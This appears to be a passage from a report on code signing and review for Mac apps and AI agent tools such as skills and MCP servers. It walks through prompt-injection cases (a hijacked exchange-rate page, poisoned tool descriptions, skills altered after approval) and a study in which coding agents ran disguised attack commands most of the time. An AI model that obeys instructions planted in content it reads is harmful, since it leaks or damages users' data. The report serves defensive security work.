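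Zhao and colleagues also found 3,484 groups of certificates, each belonging to one holder under the same or slightly different names. In 315 cases, malware used such duplicates to survive a revocation. The Shlayer attackers similarly moved to another Developer ID within a day. An issuer that revokes one certificate without looking for the same applicant's others may delay an attacker only briefly.

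Higher certificate prices may not deter attackers much. Among the ten largest issuers, the researchers found no significant relationship between a certificate's price and how many of the issuer's certificates attackers abused. Ten issuers are too few to rule out a modest effect, but careful identity checks seem more likely to prevent abuse than high fees.

The Windows figures probably make revocation look worse than it is on Macs. Apple issues the certificates, keeps copies of what it notarized and controls the software that checks for revocations, so it can cut off a developer everywhere within hours. A company that builds its own signed allowlist would have the same advantage if it controlled both the list and the software that checks it.

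### Flaws that let software skip the check

Malware sometimes needs no notarization ticket or certificate because Gatekeeper never checks it. Accounts of these failures often group different problems together. Dalton's *Gatekeeping in macOS* classifies a failure as a bypass if it involves an error in Gatekeeper or a service it relies on, or if the quarantine mark was never attached to a download. Deleting the mark is not necessarily a bypass, because macOS supports it. Dalton found that legitimate updaters, such as Google Chrome's, delete the mark far more often than attackers do.

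The most serious example came to light in April 2021. *All Your Macs Are Belong To Us* (Wardle, 2021) describes a flaw in every recent version of macOS that let a downloaded app bypass quarantine, Gatekeeper and the notarization requirement. The makers of Shlayer, who had gotten their malware notarized less than a year earlier, exploited the flaw before Apple fixed it in macOS 11.3. On a Mac without the update, attackers who knew about the flaw could bypass Apple's scan and identity checks, however good those checks were.

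A missing quarantine mark can have the same effect without any error by Apple. Dalton found that Arc, a new web browser, did not apply the mark to downloads. Its maker fixed this before Dalton's article came out. Before the fix, Arc's users had less protection than people who downloaded the same files with Safari, and probably did not know it.

In July 2026 the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk reported the weakness, mentioned in the previous section, that lets an overwritten app escape Gatekeeper. Apple was unconcerned. In *Researchers say they've found a way around macOS' anti-malware security measures*, Sellers (2026) thought Apple's position was reasonable but still saw some risk. An attacker who already has a program running on the Mac could use the weakness to replace an app that the user has come to trust. Apple could close the gap only by checking locally built software more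 strictly, which would be a nuisance for every developer who compiles a program.

### Persuading the user

Many attackers persuade the user to override Gatekeeper rather than attack it directly. For years, malicious disk images opened a window telling the victim to right-click the app and choose Open, which was the quick way to override Gatekeeper's refusal. Apple removed that shortcut in 2024, but MacSync and CrashStealer still displayed the instruction, even though their installers were notarized and would have opened with an ordinary double-click. Xhaflaire thinks the instruction in CrashStealer served mainly to get the victim to run the app.

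Another approach uses Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. In a ClickFix attack, the attacker tricks the victim into copying a command and pasting it there. The command is encoded so the victim can't tell what it does. When run, it decodes itself and downloads the malware. In a variation, the victim drags a script file into the Terminal window. Xhaflaire reports that earlier versions of MacSync relied mainly on these two methods.

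Attacks that get users to paste a command into Terminal work because Gatekeeper does not apply its app rule to commands or scripts, and curl does not add a quarantine mark to the files it downloads. The user may therefore see no refusal to override, so the extra steps Apple added in System Settings for overriding one do not protect someone who pastes such a command.

Malware can keep tricking the user once it is running, when no check at launch can help. CrashStealer shows a password prompt that looks like one from macOS, tests the password immediately and asks again until the victim enters the right one. It then uses the password to unlock the keychain, where macOS stores the victim's other passwords.

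### What the gate costs attackers

Gatekeeper does make malware harder to distribute. Objective-See showed macOS blocking un-notarized installers from a campaign similar to the 2020 Shlayer campaign. To get past that block, an attacker needs a developer account under some name and has to give Apple a copy of the malware that passes its scan. The Eclectic Light Company called notarizing malware a "big gamble" because even a successful submission helps Apple improve its detection.

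*Notarized Mac Malware* goes further and suggests that the real benefit of notarization may be the archive it creates. Once Apple learns of one malicious app, it can search earlier submissions for related ones and disable them before they spread widely. This is plausible, and an ordinary blocklist has no such archive. But the new Shlayer installers still worked two days after the first revocation. The ChillyHell case also weakens the argument. The security company Mandiant had described that malware family in a private report in 2023, and one of the samples it listed came from the same developer account as the notarized copy that Jamf found two years later. A search by account could have turned up that copy, but Apple may never have seen Mandiant's report, and it can use the archive only if it knows what to look for.

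Fast revocation limits how many people a campaign can reach. It does less for those already reached, as Intego noted of Shlayer. Revoking the certificate used to sign CrashStealer's installer doesn't remove the program the installer downloaded, which has only an ad hoc signature. That program also copies and re-signs itself, which changes its hashes, so a blocklist of known hashes could miss the new copy.

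Revocation can also go wrong. One reader who commented on *Notarized Mac Malware* lost a day of work when Apple cut off a legitimate developer, apparently by mistake. This is a single anecdote, but Apple's central control does allow it to block legitimate software as quickly as malware, within hours.

Attackers' behavior is perhaps the best evidence that these controls matter. Xhaflaire sees a broader trend toward signed and notarized Mac malware, and attackers would have little reason to go to this trouble if unsigned malware worked as well. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that attackers on Windows turned to certificates from recognized issuers after 2012, possibly because Windows had begun to check signatures more strictly. Both trends suggest that checking signatures made attacks harder, but they don't show how many attackers gave up and how many got their malware signed.

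None of these studies compares infections on similar computers with and without such checks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Infection counts from before and after Gatekeeper can't establish it either. Apple turned Gatekeeper on by default for everyone who installed Mountain Lion, which left no comparable group without it, and Macs became more popular targets over the same years. In 2020, eight years after Gatekeeper's introduction, Malwarebytes reported that it was detecting more threats per Mac than per Windows PC for the first time. That count includes adware, which made up the vast majority of Mac threats in Kaspersky's figures for 2019. It also can't show how many more infections there would have been if Macs had opened every download without checking.

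## Choosing what to sign when the software is an agent tool

Whoever sets up a signed allowlist must first decide what each signature will cover. This was fairly easy for Apple because most of what determines a Mac app's behavior is in one bundle. An agent tool's parts can be more scattered. Larkfield might offer invoice-reader as a program that runs on the customer's machine or as a service on its own servers. Either way, the model reads a description to decide when to use the tool, and a skill from Larkfield might tell the model what to do with the totals. Signing one of these parts does not protect the others.

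| Part of the tool | What a signature can cover | What it leaves out | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill folder | Every file, including instructions and scripts | Web pages and programs that the instructions point to | In use |
| Local server's package | The server's code and everything shipped with it | The user's settings and anything the server downloads later | In use, but the official checking tool did not work as of June |
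| Dependencies | Copies inside the package, or a hash of the full set | Whatever an installer downloads by name | Signed copies in use; signed hashes of the set proposed |
| Tool definition | The tool's name, description and input schema | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | Proposed |
| Content fetched during a task | The message that carries the content | Whether the content is true or harmless | Proposed |
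| Remote server | The server's address and its operator's identity | The code behind the address | Address checks in use; fuller credentials proposed |

### Skill folders

NVIDIA has adopted a format for signing a skill as a whole folder. Its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the publisher puts a signature file, skill.oms.sig, at the top level of the folder. By default, the signature covers everything else in the folder, including subfolders. This is a detached signature, meaning it is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the files it covers.

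The format is OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, designed it for AI models, which also come as collections of related files. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, the signing program hashes each file separately and then signs the list of hashes. If the folder has files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at the paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then in simplified form

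*L* = [(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))]

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *L*)

This resembles Apple's code directory, which also lets one signature protect many parts. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in the signature file. The innermost layer is the list, written in a standard format for statements about software. An envelope around it adds the signature, so one file can hold both. The outer layer uses a format from Sigstore, an open-source code-signing project. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a program that creates these files, says this layer also contains the material needed to check the signature.

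OMS lets a publisher sign with a certificate, as NVIDIA does, or with a bare key pair. The certificate can come from the publisher's own company or be self-signed. OMS also supports Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in with an existing account instead of looking after a long-lived key.

To see what this protects, suppose Larkfield publishes a skill of four files, plus the signature:

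```
invoice-review/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/total.py
├── references/tax-rules.md
├── assets/report.csv
└── skill.oms.sig
```

SKILL.md contains instructions for the model to run total.py, apply the tax rules and fill in the report. It also links to a page on Larkfield's website that lists the day's exchange rates. Larkfield reviews the folder, signs it and publishes it.

An attacker who gets a copy changes one line of SKILL.md to tell the model to upload every invoice. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the list, so the check fails. The attacker could also replace the hash in the list, but then the list's signature would be invalid.

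The attacker tries again, leaving the four files alone and adding a fifth, scripts/csv.py. All four hashes still match and the signature on the list is still valid, but a strict check fails because it also looks for files that are not on the list. The option `--ignore-unsigned-files` turns off the search for extra files, and the folder would then pass. The added file could be enough for an attack, because if total.py loads Python's standard csv module, Python looks in the script's own folder first and loads the attacker's csv.py instead. Gatekeeper opens some apps from a random location to prevent a similar trick with plug-ins.

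NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production releases unless there is a documented reason to permit extra files. A skill that saves its results in its own folder will fail the next strict check, but the publisher can avoid this by having the skill write somewhere else.

Finally, the attacker breaks into Larkfield's website and adds a sentence to the exchange-rate page telling AI agents to email the invoices to a new address. The skill folder, including the link in SKILL.md, hasn't changed, so all the hashes match and even a strict check passes. The model then opens the page and may follow the new sentence as if it were an instruction. Text that does this from within data the agent reads is called a prompt injection.

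The check also depends on where the customer gets NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA distributes through its public skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over the repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together. Only customers who had saved the original certificate would notice, because the new signature would not match it.

An Agent Plugins package can include a signed skill, since the signature, skill.oms.sig, is a file in the skill's folder. This partly makes up for the format's lack of a signature field. But the signature doesn't cover the MCP server settings elsewhere in the plugin, and the format doesn't require clients to look for it.

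### Local servers and their dependencies

Anthropic's package format for local MCP servers is the MCP bundle, a ZIP archive (.mcpb) that contains the server and a manifest. Users can install a bundle in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, with a few clicks.

Anthropic's *MCPB CLI Documentation* describes how a developer signs a bundle. The signing tool computes a signature over the entire archive and appends it to the end of the file, between two markers. The signature uses PKCS#7, an established standard that lets it include the signer's certificates. Because it covers the entire archive, adding or editing a file invalidates the signature.

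The signature also covers most of the server's dependencies, the outside code libraries it relies on. Anthropic lists bundling all dependencies among the format's characteristics. An attacker who compromises a library can make a server malicious without touching the server's own code. If the package only named its libraries and an installer downloaded them later, the same signed package could behave differently over time. Bundling fixes the copies at the time of signing, although a library that was already malicious will be signed too. The packing tool makes review harder than necessary because, by default, it leaves out package-lock.json and yarn.lock, the files in which JavaScript projects record the exact version of each library.

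The signature still doesn't cover some things that affect a server's behavior. Claude Desktop supplies Node.js, which runs servers written in JavaScript. The user supplies settings during installation, which can include passwords for other services and the folders the server may open. A user could therefore install a correctly signed file server and give it access to every document on the machine.

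The larger problem with bundles is verifying their signatures. Anthropic's tool has a command for this, `mcpb verify`, but in *fix*, a code change proposed in March 2026, project collaborator bryan-anthropic explained that it reported every signed bundle as unsigned. The command relied on a function that an outside library had not yet implemented, and it treated the resulting error as a missing signature. The automated test missed the bug because it accepted "unsigned" as a correct result for a signed bundle. The collaborator closed the proposal in favor of another developer's version, and a third developer was still submitting a fix on June 2.

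Publishers have had to work around the fault. The release instructions in *stackql mcpb packaging* describe the command as broken and call only for a check that the bundle ends with a signature block. That check can confirm that the signing step ran, but it would be useless against an attacker, who can append a meaningless block.

It is also doubtful that Claude Desktop verifies these signatures. Anthropic describes an installation screen where the user reviews the bundle's details and permissions, but does not mention a signature check. Anthropic's article introducing the format lists other safeguards, such as encrypted storage for passwords and company-set blocklists for particular extensions or publishers. The app may have a signature check that these pages omit, but a company should test the app with an altered bundle before relying on such a check.

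Even a working check would not help much if the client also accepted unsigned bundles. A bundle without its signature is still a valid ZIP archive, and Anthropic's tool includes an `unsign` command for developers. An attacker could strip Larkfield's signature, alter the server and pass the result off as a Larkfield bundle that was never signed. Gatekeeper avoids this by refusing downloaded apps that lack an approved signature, and a client for agent tools would need the same rule.

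Anthropic checks plugins with a hash instead of a signature in at least one product, the edition of Claude Desktop that organizations run on third-party platforms. According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, an administrator can publish a list of plugins on a web server, with the SHA-256 hash of each plugin's ZIP archive. Claude Desktop checks every archive against its hash before unpacking it, and if one fails, it installs nothing from that download. This catches damaged or swapped archives, but the list and the archives must come from the same web server, so somebody who controls that server can change both. Administrators who keep their plugins in a Git repository can get better protection by pinning the repository to one exact revision in the settings they send to each machine, because an attacker who controls only the repository cannot change those settings.

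### Tool definitions

An MCP server defines each tool by its name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema listing the inputs it accepts. The description is a security risk because the model reads it and may follow instructions in it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could extract a user's entire WhatsApp chat history through instructions hidden in its description. The server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, which researchers call a rug pull.

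Several proposals would have somebody sign the definition. Acharya and Gupta's version is a tool attestation record, which the server publishes for each tool *t*:

TAR(*t*) = Sign(*skₛ*, *H*(def(*t*)) ‖ version(*t*) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(*t*))

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end before signing. The terms are:

- *skₛ*, the private key of the server that offers the tool;
- *H*(def(*t*)), the hash of the tool's definition, which changes if anybody rewrites the description;
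- version(*t*), the version number, which lets a client notice if the server has gone back to an older release;
- timestamp, the time of the record;
- deps(*t*), a hash of the tool's dependency tree, meaning its libraries, the libraries they use, and so on.

Before each call, the client would verify the signature with the server's public key, compare the definition's hash with the one the user approved, check that the version number had not decreased, and compare the dependency hash with known good values. The client would have to remember the last version number, because an old record's signature stays valid. The proposal also includes a log of all records, modeled on the public logs that show which website certificates each certificate authority has issued.

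Acharya and Gupta have not built this system. They estimate that the checks would add less than two milliseconds to a call, far less than the time a model takes to respond. They also calculate that this part of their design would address 39% of the 23 kinds of attack they list, but they got that figure by matching defenses to attacks without testing them.

The formula has no term for the tool's own code, so a developer could rewrite the program that carries out the call without invalidating the existing record, as long as the definition, version number and libraries stayed the same. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that, in general, a signature can show that a definition is unchanged but not that the tool still does what the definition describes. For a local server, a company can close this gap by also signing the package. The definition's signature is still useful there, because a server can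 generate descriptions while it runs that differ from anything a reviewer saw in the package.

An older proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), takes a similar approach. As Acharya and Gupta summarize it, ETDI ties each definition to a verified identity through OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting one service limited access to another. A version of a definition can't be changed, so a publisher must release a new version to change a description. A client that has pinned the old version can refuse the new one or ask the user. ETDI also includes rules about what each tool may access.

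*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) has the most detailed format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and this one was last revised in August 2026. Sharif submitted the first version in March as an individual, and no working group had adopted it at that point, so MCPS is a proposal rather than a standard.

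In MCPS, a tool's author signs four fields: the name, the description, the input schema and, optionally, the web origin from which the tool should be served. The last field lets a client notice when a different server is offering a copy of the signed tool. MCPS also addresses a practical difficulty that the formula above passes over. Two programs can write the same definition in slightly different ways. One may write a number as 1 and another as 1.0, and the hashes will then differ although the meaning is the same. MCPS therefore has every program convert the definition to one standard form, *C*, before hashing or signing it:

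tool hash = SHA-256(*C*(name, description, input schema, origin))

The client trusts and stores this hash on first use. If the hash later changes, the client can warn the user or reject the tool.

MCPS's signed fields omit the version number and dependency information that Acharya and Gupta include. The record gives a signing date, but the date is not signed, so somebody could alter it without breaking the signature. A server could therefore offer a new customer an old definition that its author had since withdrawn, and the signature would pass. A returning customer's client would detect that the hash had changed. The two designs would be fairly simple to combine by adding a version number and a date to the fields that the author signs.

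### Content that arrives during a task

Nobody can sign the exchange-rate page in Larkfield's skill in advance, nor can they sign search results, incoming emails or the rows of a live database. The makers of MacSync and CrashStealer exploited the same gap with notarized Mac apps that downloaded their malicious parts after installation. With an agent, downloaded text can also do harm without being a program.

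A publisher can shrink the gap when the content rarely changes. Larkfield could copy its tax guidance into the skill folder, as it did with tax-rules.md, and sign a new release when the rules change. It could also put a page's hash in the signed folder and have a script refuse any page that doesn't match. Neither method works for exchange rates, which are useful only if they are current.

MCPS offers a different kind of protection, in which clients and servers would sign every message they exchange, including the results of tool calls. Each message would also carry a timestamp and a random number to stop an attacker from recording it and sending it again later. A signed result shows which server sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. But if an agent asks an email server for today's messages and one of them is from an attacker, the server's correctly signed reply will include the attacker's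 text.

### Remote servers

Remote servers are the hardest case because the customer never receives the program. Suppose Larkfield runs invoice-reader on its own machines, and a company adds the server's web address to its allowlist after a careful review. A month later, Larkfield installs new code that also sends a copy of every invoice to an advertising firm. The address, tool name, description and input schema stay the same.

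The client connects as usual over TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, and the certificate correctly shows that it has reached Larkfield's domain. The definition has the same hash as before, so an MCPS signature would pass. The server's MCPS "passport", a signed credential that ties the server's key to its web origin, would also pass because it has a field for a version number but none for a hash of the server's code. Acharya and Gupta's record would have to change only if the libraries did, and the client has no way to inspect those libraries. The server computes the dependency hash and signs it with its own key, so a dishonest operator can keep publishing the old value.

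Current products have the same limit. The edition of Claude Desktop described above identifies a remote server by its URL and does not follow redirects to other addresses. This helps prevent connections to the wrong server, but it cannot detect when the code on an approved server changes.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a fuller credential for agents. They point out that a TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name but doesn't identify who built the software or what code is running. Their Agent Identity Card would separately identify the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting where the package runs, with a signature for each. The card would at least make the operator state which package is in use, and a false statement might have legal consequences. *InterSAGE* is a design paper and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

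A signed statement about the package is still not evidence that the server is running it. Acharya and Gupta suggest reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. These help a customer who has the program and wants to compare it with the source, but a remote server's customer does not have the program the server is running. Hardware attestation could show the customer what is running. A security chip in the server measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement, which the client compares with the hash of an approved release. The operator would have to use suitable machines and get approval for every update, which many online services would find impractical because they release new code several times a day. The approved code could also pass the customer's data to another service that the chip does not measure.

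A company that needs more certainty can ask the publisher for the server's package and run it on its own machines. It can then sign and pin the package like any local server, but it also has to maintain it. This won't work for services that depend on the operator's own data, such as a bank's payment system. At least at Anthropic, distribution is also moving away from standalone local packages. Its public directory no longer accepts MCP bundles, and Anthropic tells developers who want a listing to build a remote server or put their local server in a plugin.

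Adding a remote server to an allowlist thus means approving its operator and whatever code the operator installs later. This resembles Gatekeeper's certificate conditions without notarization. It is also weaker because if a server runs harmful code for a week and then goes back to its old code, customers may have no copy of the harmful version to examine. When Apple notarized the ChillyHell malware by mistake, a copy survived that researchers could examine four years later.

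## Reviewing a tool before approval and after it changes

Somebody has to decide which tools deserve a signature. Apple makes this decision for Mac software through notarization, but agent tools have no reviewer that everyone relies on. Some registries have let almost anyone publish. One is ClawHub, a public registry of skills for a personal agent called OpenClaw. Snyk, which sells software security products, found that publishing there took only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. At the time, ClawHub required no signature and did no security review, though by June 2026 it had a detector for malicious skills.

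A reviewer of agent tools has to judge prose as well as code. That judgment can go out of date, because publishers release new versions and the web pages a skill links to can change at any time.

### NVIDIA's release process

NVIDIA reviews the skills that its product teams write before it publishes them. It describes five stages of review in *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, with one question to answer at each stage. Suppose a company copied this process for its own allowlist, and Larkfield submitted the invoice-review skill.

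| Stage | Question it answers | How invoice-review could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Is the skill safe to run? | total.py sends invoices to an unknown address |
| Duplicate check | Does the catalog already have this skill? | Another approved skill does the same job |
| Live test | Does the skill improve an agent's work? | Agents make more mistakes with the skill than without it |
| Skill card | What does the skill do, and who owns it? | The card names no owner |
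| Signature | Is this the version that the reviewers approved? | Somebody edited SKILL.md after the review |

NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for ordinary software problems such as vulnerable libraries and scripts that read passwords. It also looks for problems specific to agents, including hidden instructions and skills that request more access than their purpose requires. Authors must fix serious findings or record why NVIDIA accepts them. The signature covers every file, but the scan skips some folders, including the one with the test materials, so a signed skill can contain unscanned files that an agent might open.

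The duplicate check compares what skills do, so that NVIDIA does not publish one capability under two names. It might also expose a malicious copy of a popular skill, but only if the original is in the same catalog.

For the live test, agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, first with the skill and then without it, and NVIDIA scores several aspects of their work each time. The difference is the skill's contribution:

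contribution = score with the skill − score without it

If agents total 14 of 20 batches of invoices correctly on their own and 17 with the invoice-review skill, the skill adds 3 correct batches. NVIDIA holds back a skill that doesn't improve the agents' work, even if the scan found nothing wrong, while Apple's notarization has no such requirement.

The sandbox is essential because this stage runs the skill. PromptArmor, another security company, examined the skill check in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which scans a skill and then tries it out. The company pointed out that by the time a malicious skill reaches the trial, the harm has probably happened. A live test can also miss an attack that waits for a particular date or user.

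The skill card is the least independent evidence because the author supplies most of its content. A reviewer checks the card, and the first question on NVIDIA's review list is whether the description matches what the skill's files do. Signing comes last because any later edit would invalidate the signature. NVIDIA described signing as an experiment when it announced verified skills. The sample command in that announcement includes `--ignore-unsigned-files`, so a developer who copies it will not notice if an attacker has added a file.

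### How well scanners work

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for suspicious patterns. Others use a language model to read the whole skill. VirusTotal (2026), for example, began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to analyze OpenClaw skills, starting with SKILL.md and then the scripts it refers to. The model summarizes what a skill does, such as downloading a program or reading private files, regardless of its stated purpose.

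Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare the claims with the behavior. They list 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over a network. For a skill *s*, *D*(*s*) is the set of capabilities that its description declares and *A*(*s*) is the set that its code and instructions use. Two kinds of mismatch are possible:

*U*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *D*(*s*), the capabilities the skill uses without declaring them

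*O*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) \ *A*(*s*), the capabilities it declares but never uses

Suppose invoice-review declares that it reads and writes files, but total.py also sends data over the network. Then *U* contains one item, sending data, and the reviewer knows what to ask Larkfield about. The method fills in the sets by combining programs that analyze code with a language model that reads the prose. The code analysis can also trace some data from where a script reads it to where the script sends it.

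Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. Their classifier labeled 163,754 mismatches, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. A company that rejected every skill with a mismatch would therefore reject most of the registry, largely because of poor documentation. The classifier labeled 96% of the mismatches involving instructions for controlling the agent as hostile, but only 10% of those involving files. Nobody has confirmed these labels individually, so they are best treated as leads for a reviewer.

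Wu and colleagues also built a detector that uses this evidence. It flags a skill if a language model classifies the skill as malicious or if the evidence alone indicates a high risk. The second condition caught a skill that the model had classified as safe but that hid a program for controlling the computer remotely. They tested the detector on 906 skills and compared it with a rule-based part of Cisco's skill scanner and with a single reading by the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6.

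| Method | Real malicious skills caught (of 44) | Artificial malicious skills caught (of 360) | Harmless skills flagged (of 502) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scanner | 39% | 34% | 18.1% |
| One reading by a language model | 32% | 73% | 0.6% |
| Behavioral integrity verification | 64% | 96% | 2.2% |

The detector caught 93% of the malicious skills overall, but most of those were artificial attacks that the researchers had generated with published methods. The 64% rate for real malware is more relevant to a company choosing a scanner, though with only 44 samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three-quarters. Wu and colleagues work at Palo Alto Networks, which offers employers a product for checking skills, described in its *AI Skill Security (Preview)*. They do report the weak result on real malware and acknowledge that an attacker who studies the detector's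 patterns can evade them.

Attackers can also hide instructions from human reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) examines this problem in 35,878 submitted skills. People are more likely to submit files they find suspicious, so this collection is better for studying attackers' methods than for estimating how common malicious skills are. One simple way to hide text is to put it in a comment, which a website leaves out when it displays the formatted file but a model may still read. A reviewer should therefore read the raw text that the model will receive.

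### A hypothetical marketplace

A hypothetical marketplace has 35,000 plugins, of which 350 (1%) are malicious. If its scanner catches 90% of the malicious plugins and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will catch 315 malicious plugins, miss 35 and raise about 1,730 false alarms.

Write *p* for the malicious share, *r* for the share of malicious plugins that the scanner catches and *f* for the share of harmless ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged plugin is malicious is

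*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

So more than five in six alerts are false, even though the scanner is right about most plugins. At half an hour per alert, a person would need about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, to investigate them all. The scanner is still worth having because only about one in 940 of the plugins it clears is malicious, compared with one in 100 before the scan.

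Wu and colleagues' detector caught 64% of real malware, with a 2.2% false alarm rate. A scanner that performed the same way here would catch 224 malicious plugins, miss 126 and raise about 760 false alarms. Reviewers would have less work, but over three times as many malicious plugins would get through.

The 1% is an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that checked the behavior of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Wu and colleagues' classifier put the share at 8.8%. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a report on ClawHavoc, a February 2026 campaign on ClawHub, that counted 1,184 malicious packages, roughly 20% of the skills listed there. These studies covered different registries and set different standards of proof. Results also vary by scanner.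 CraftedSignal (2026) describes an analysis of 238,180 skills in which the share that failed ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%. If the true share in the imaginary marketplace were 0.16%, about one alert in 36 would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that each attacker tries once. If an attacker could submit ten versions of a malicious plugin, and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can do better by testing versions in private and submitting only one that passes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners that skills.sh uses, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

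### Whether agents refuse what reviewers miss

The 35 malicious plugins that the scanner missed might do little damage if agents recognized them. Yang and colleagues tested this with 2,826 malicious skill files. They took 471 real Linux attack commands from a library that security teams use for practice. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, and the researchers put each command with its description in a skill file as a "mandatory preflight" step, to be run before starting work. They then asked two coding agents, which could run any command without asking a person, to build a simple web app in a folder that contained the skill.

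Across 5,629 completed runs, Google's Gemini CLI went along with the attack about 96% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen Code 72% to 74% of the time. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or mentioned it without committing to run it.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command or said that it would, whether or not any damage followed. Three small language models labeled the transcripts by majority vote. Their labels agreed moderately well for gemini-3-flash but no better than chance for qwen3-coder-plus, so the Qwen figure is less reliable, though the final labels matched human judgments well. Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they used only one fairly simple disguise. But the rates could overstate the risk to a company that requires a person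 to approve commands, and newer models may refuse more often than the two tested. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on the agent to catch what its reviewers missed.

### Skills that changed after approval

In June 2026, a security company called AIR published an experiment showing how an attacker can get a skill through review and change the attack afterward. Its researchers built a skill called brand-landingpage that offered to make a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious code in the skill's file. Its instructions directed the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth", install any missing software and spare the user the technical details. These instructions would be reasonable for a new tool, but the documentation link led to stitch-design.ai, a site that AIR controlled, instead of Google's site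 at stitch.withgoogle.com.

At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and the skill passed the scanners that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR persuaded the maintainers of a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars to include the skill. It also promoted the skill with an Instagram ad. AIR then replaced the page behind the link with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same method to steal files.

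AIR reported reaching about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has independently confirmed this number and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is much stronger than the evidence for the number, because Hoppe traced the skill through public GitHub records. The file was still in the repository in September.

A signature on brand-landingpage would have stayed valid throughout because the skill itself never changed, and scanning the same files again would probably have given the same result. Behavioral integrity verification might not have helped either, since it records that a skill contacts the network but not which site. A reviewer could have caught the problem by listing every outside address in the skill and checking who owns it. They could also have required the publisher to put the setup instructions inside the skill, where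 a signature would cover them.

A web address in a skill can become dangerous even if the skill's author didn't intend it. Documentation writers often use made-up addresses as examples, and somebody else can register them later. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills. The addresses redirected some visitors to scams and showed others something harmless, so a reviewer who checks a link again may not see what a user would see.

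Attackers can also take over the repository where a skill is stored. When the owner of a GitHub account renames it, the old name can become available to anyone. An attacker who claims that name and recreates the repository then supplies the files to everyone who downloads from the old address. The analysis that CraftedSignal describes found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this takeover. The most popular had more than 2,000 downloads. Signing does help here, because a client that checks for the original publisher's signature would reject files from an attacker who lacks that publisher's private key.

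A signature is less useful when the publisher is the attacker. In August 2026 Zenity Labs, part of another company that sells agent security, reported that attackers had copied existing skills on skills.sh and published them under similar names. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though the same user can be counted many times. If the attackers had signed their skills, the harmless and malicious versions would both have carried valid signatures from the same publisher. A customer who pinned the first version would have been safe until somebody approved the update.

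In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers hid malware inside skills that worked as advertised. AIR reported in November that it had found these skills in 487 GitHub repositories. According to *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026), each skill came with a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and a malicious library next to it. The updater loaded the library, which installed a program that steals passwords. Three scanners passed the skills.

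Most of these findings come from companies with a product to sell, which gives them an incentive to choose alarming cases and large totals. AIR, for example, had raised $50 million by September 2026 for a product that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The companies' descriptions of how an attack works deserve more confidence than their counts of victims, because other people can often check the descriptions against the same files.

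### Approving updates

Larkfield releases invoice-reader 1.3 a month after a company approved version 1.2. An allowlist of hashes would block the new version until somebody approves it, while an allowlist of signers would allow it immediately.

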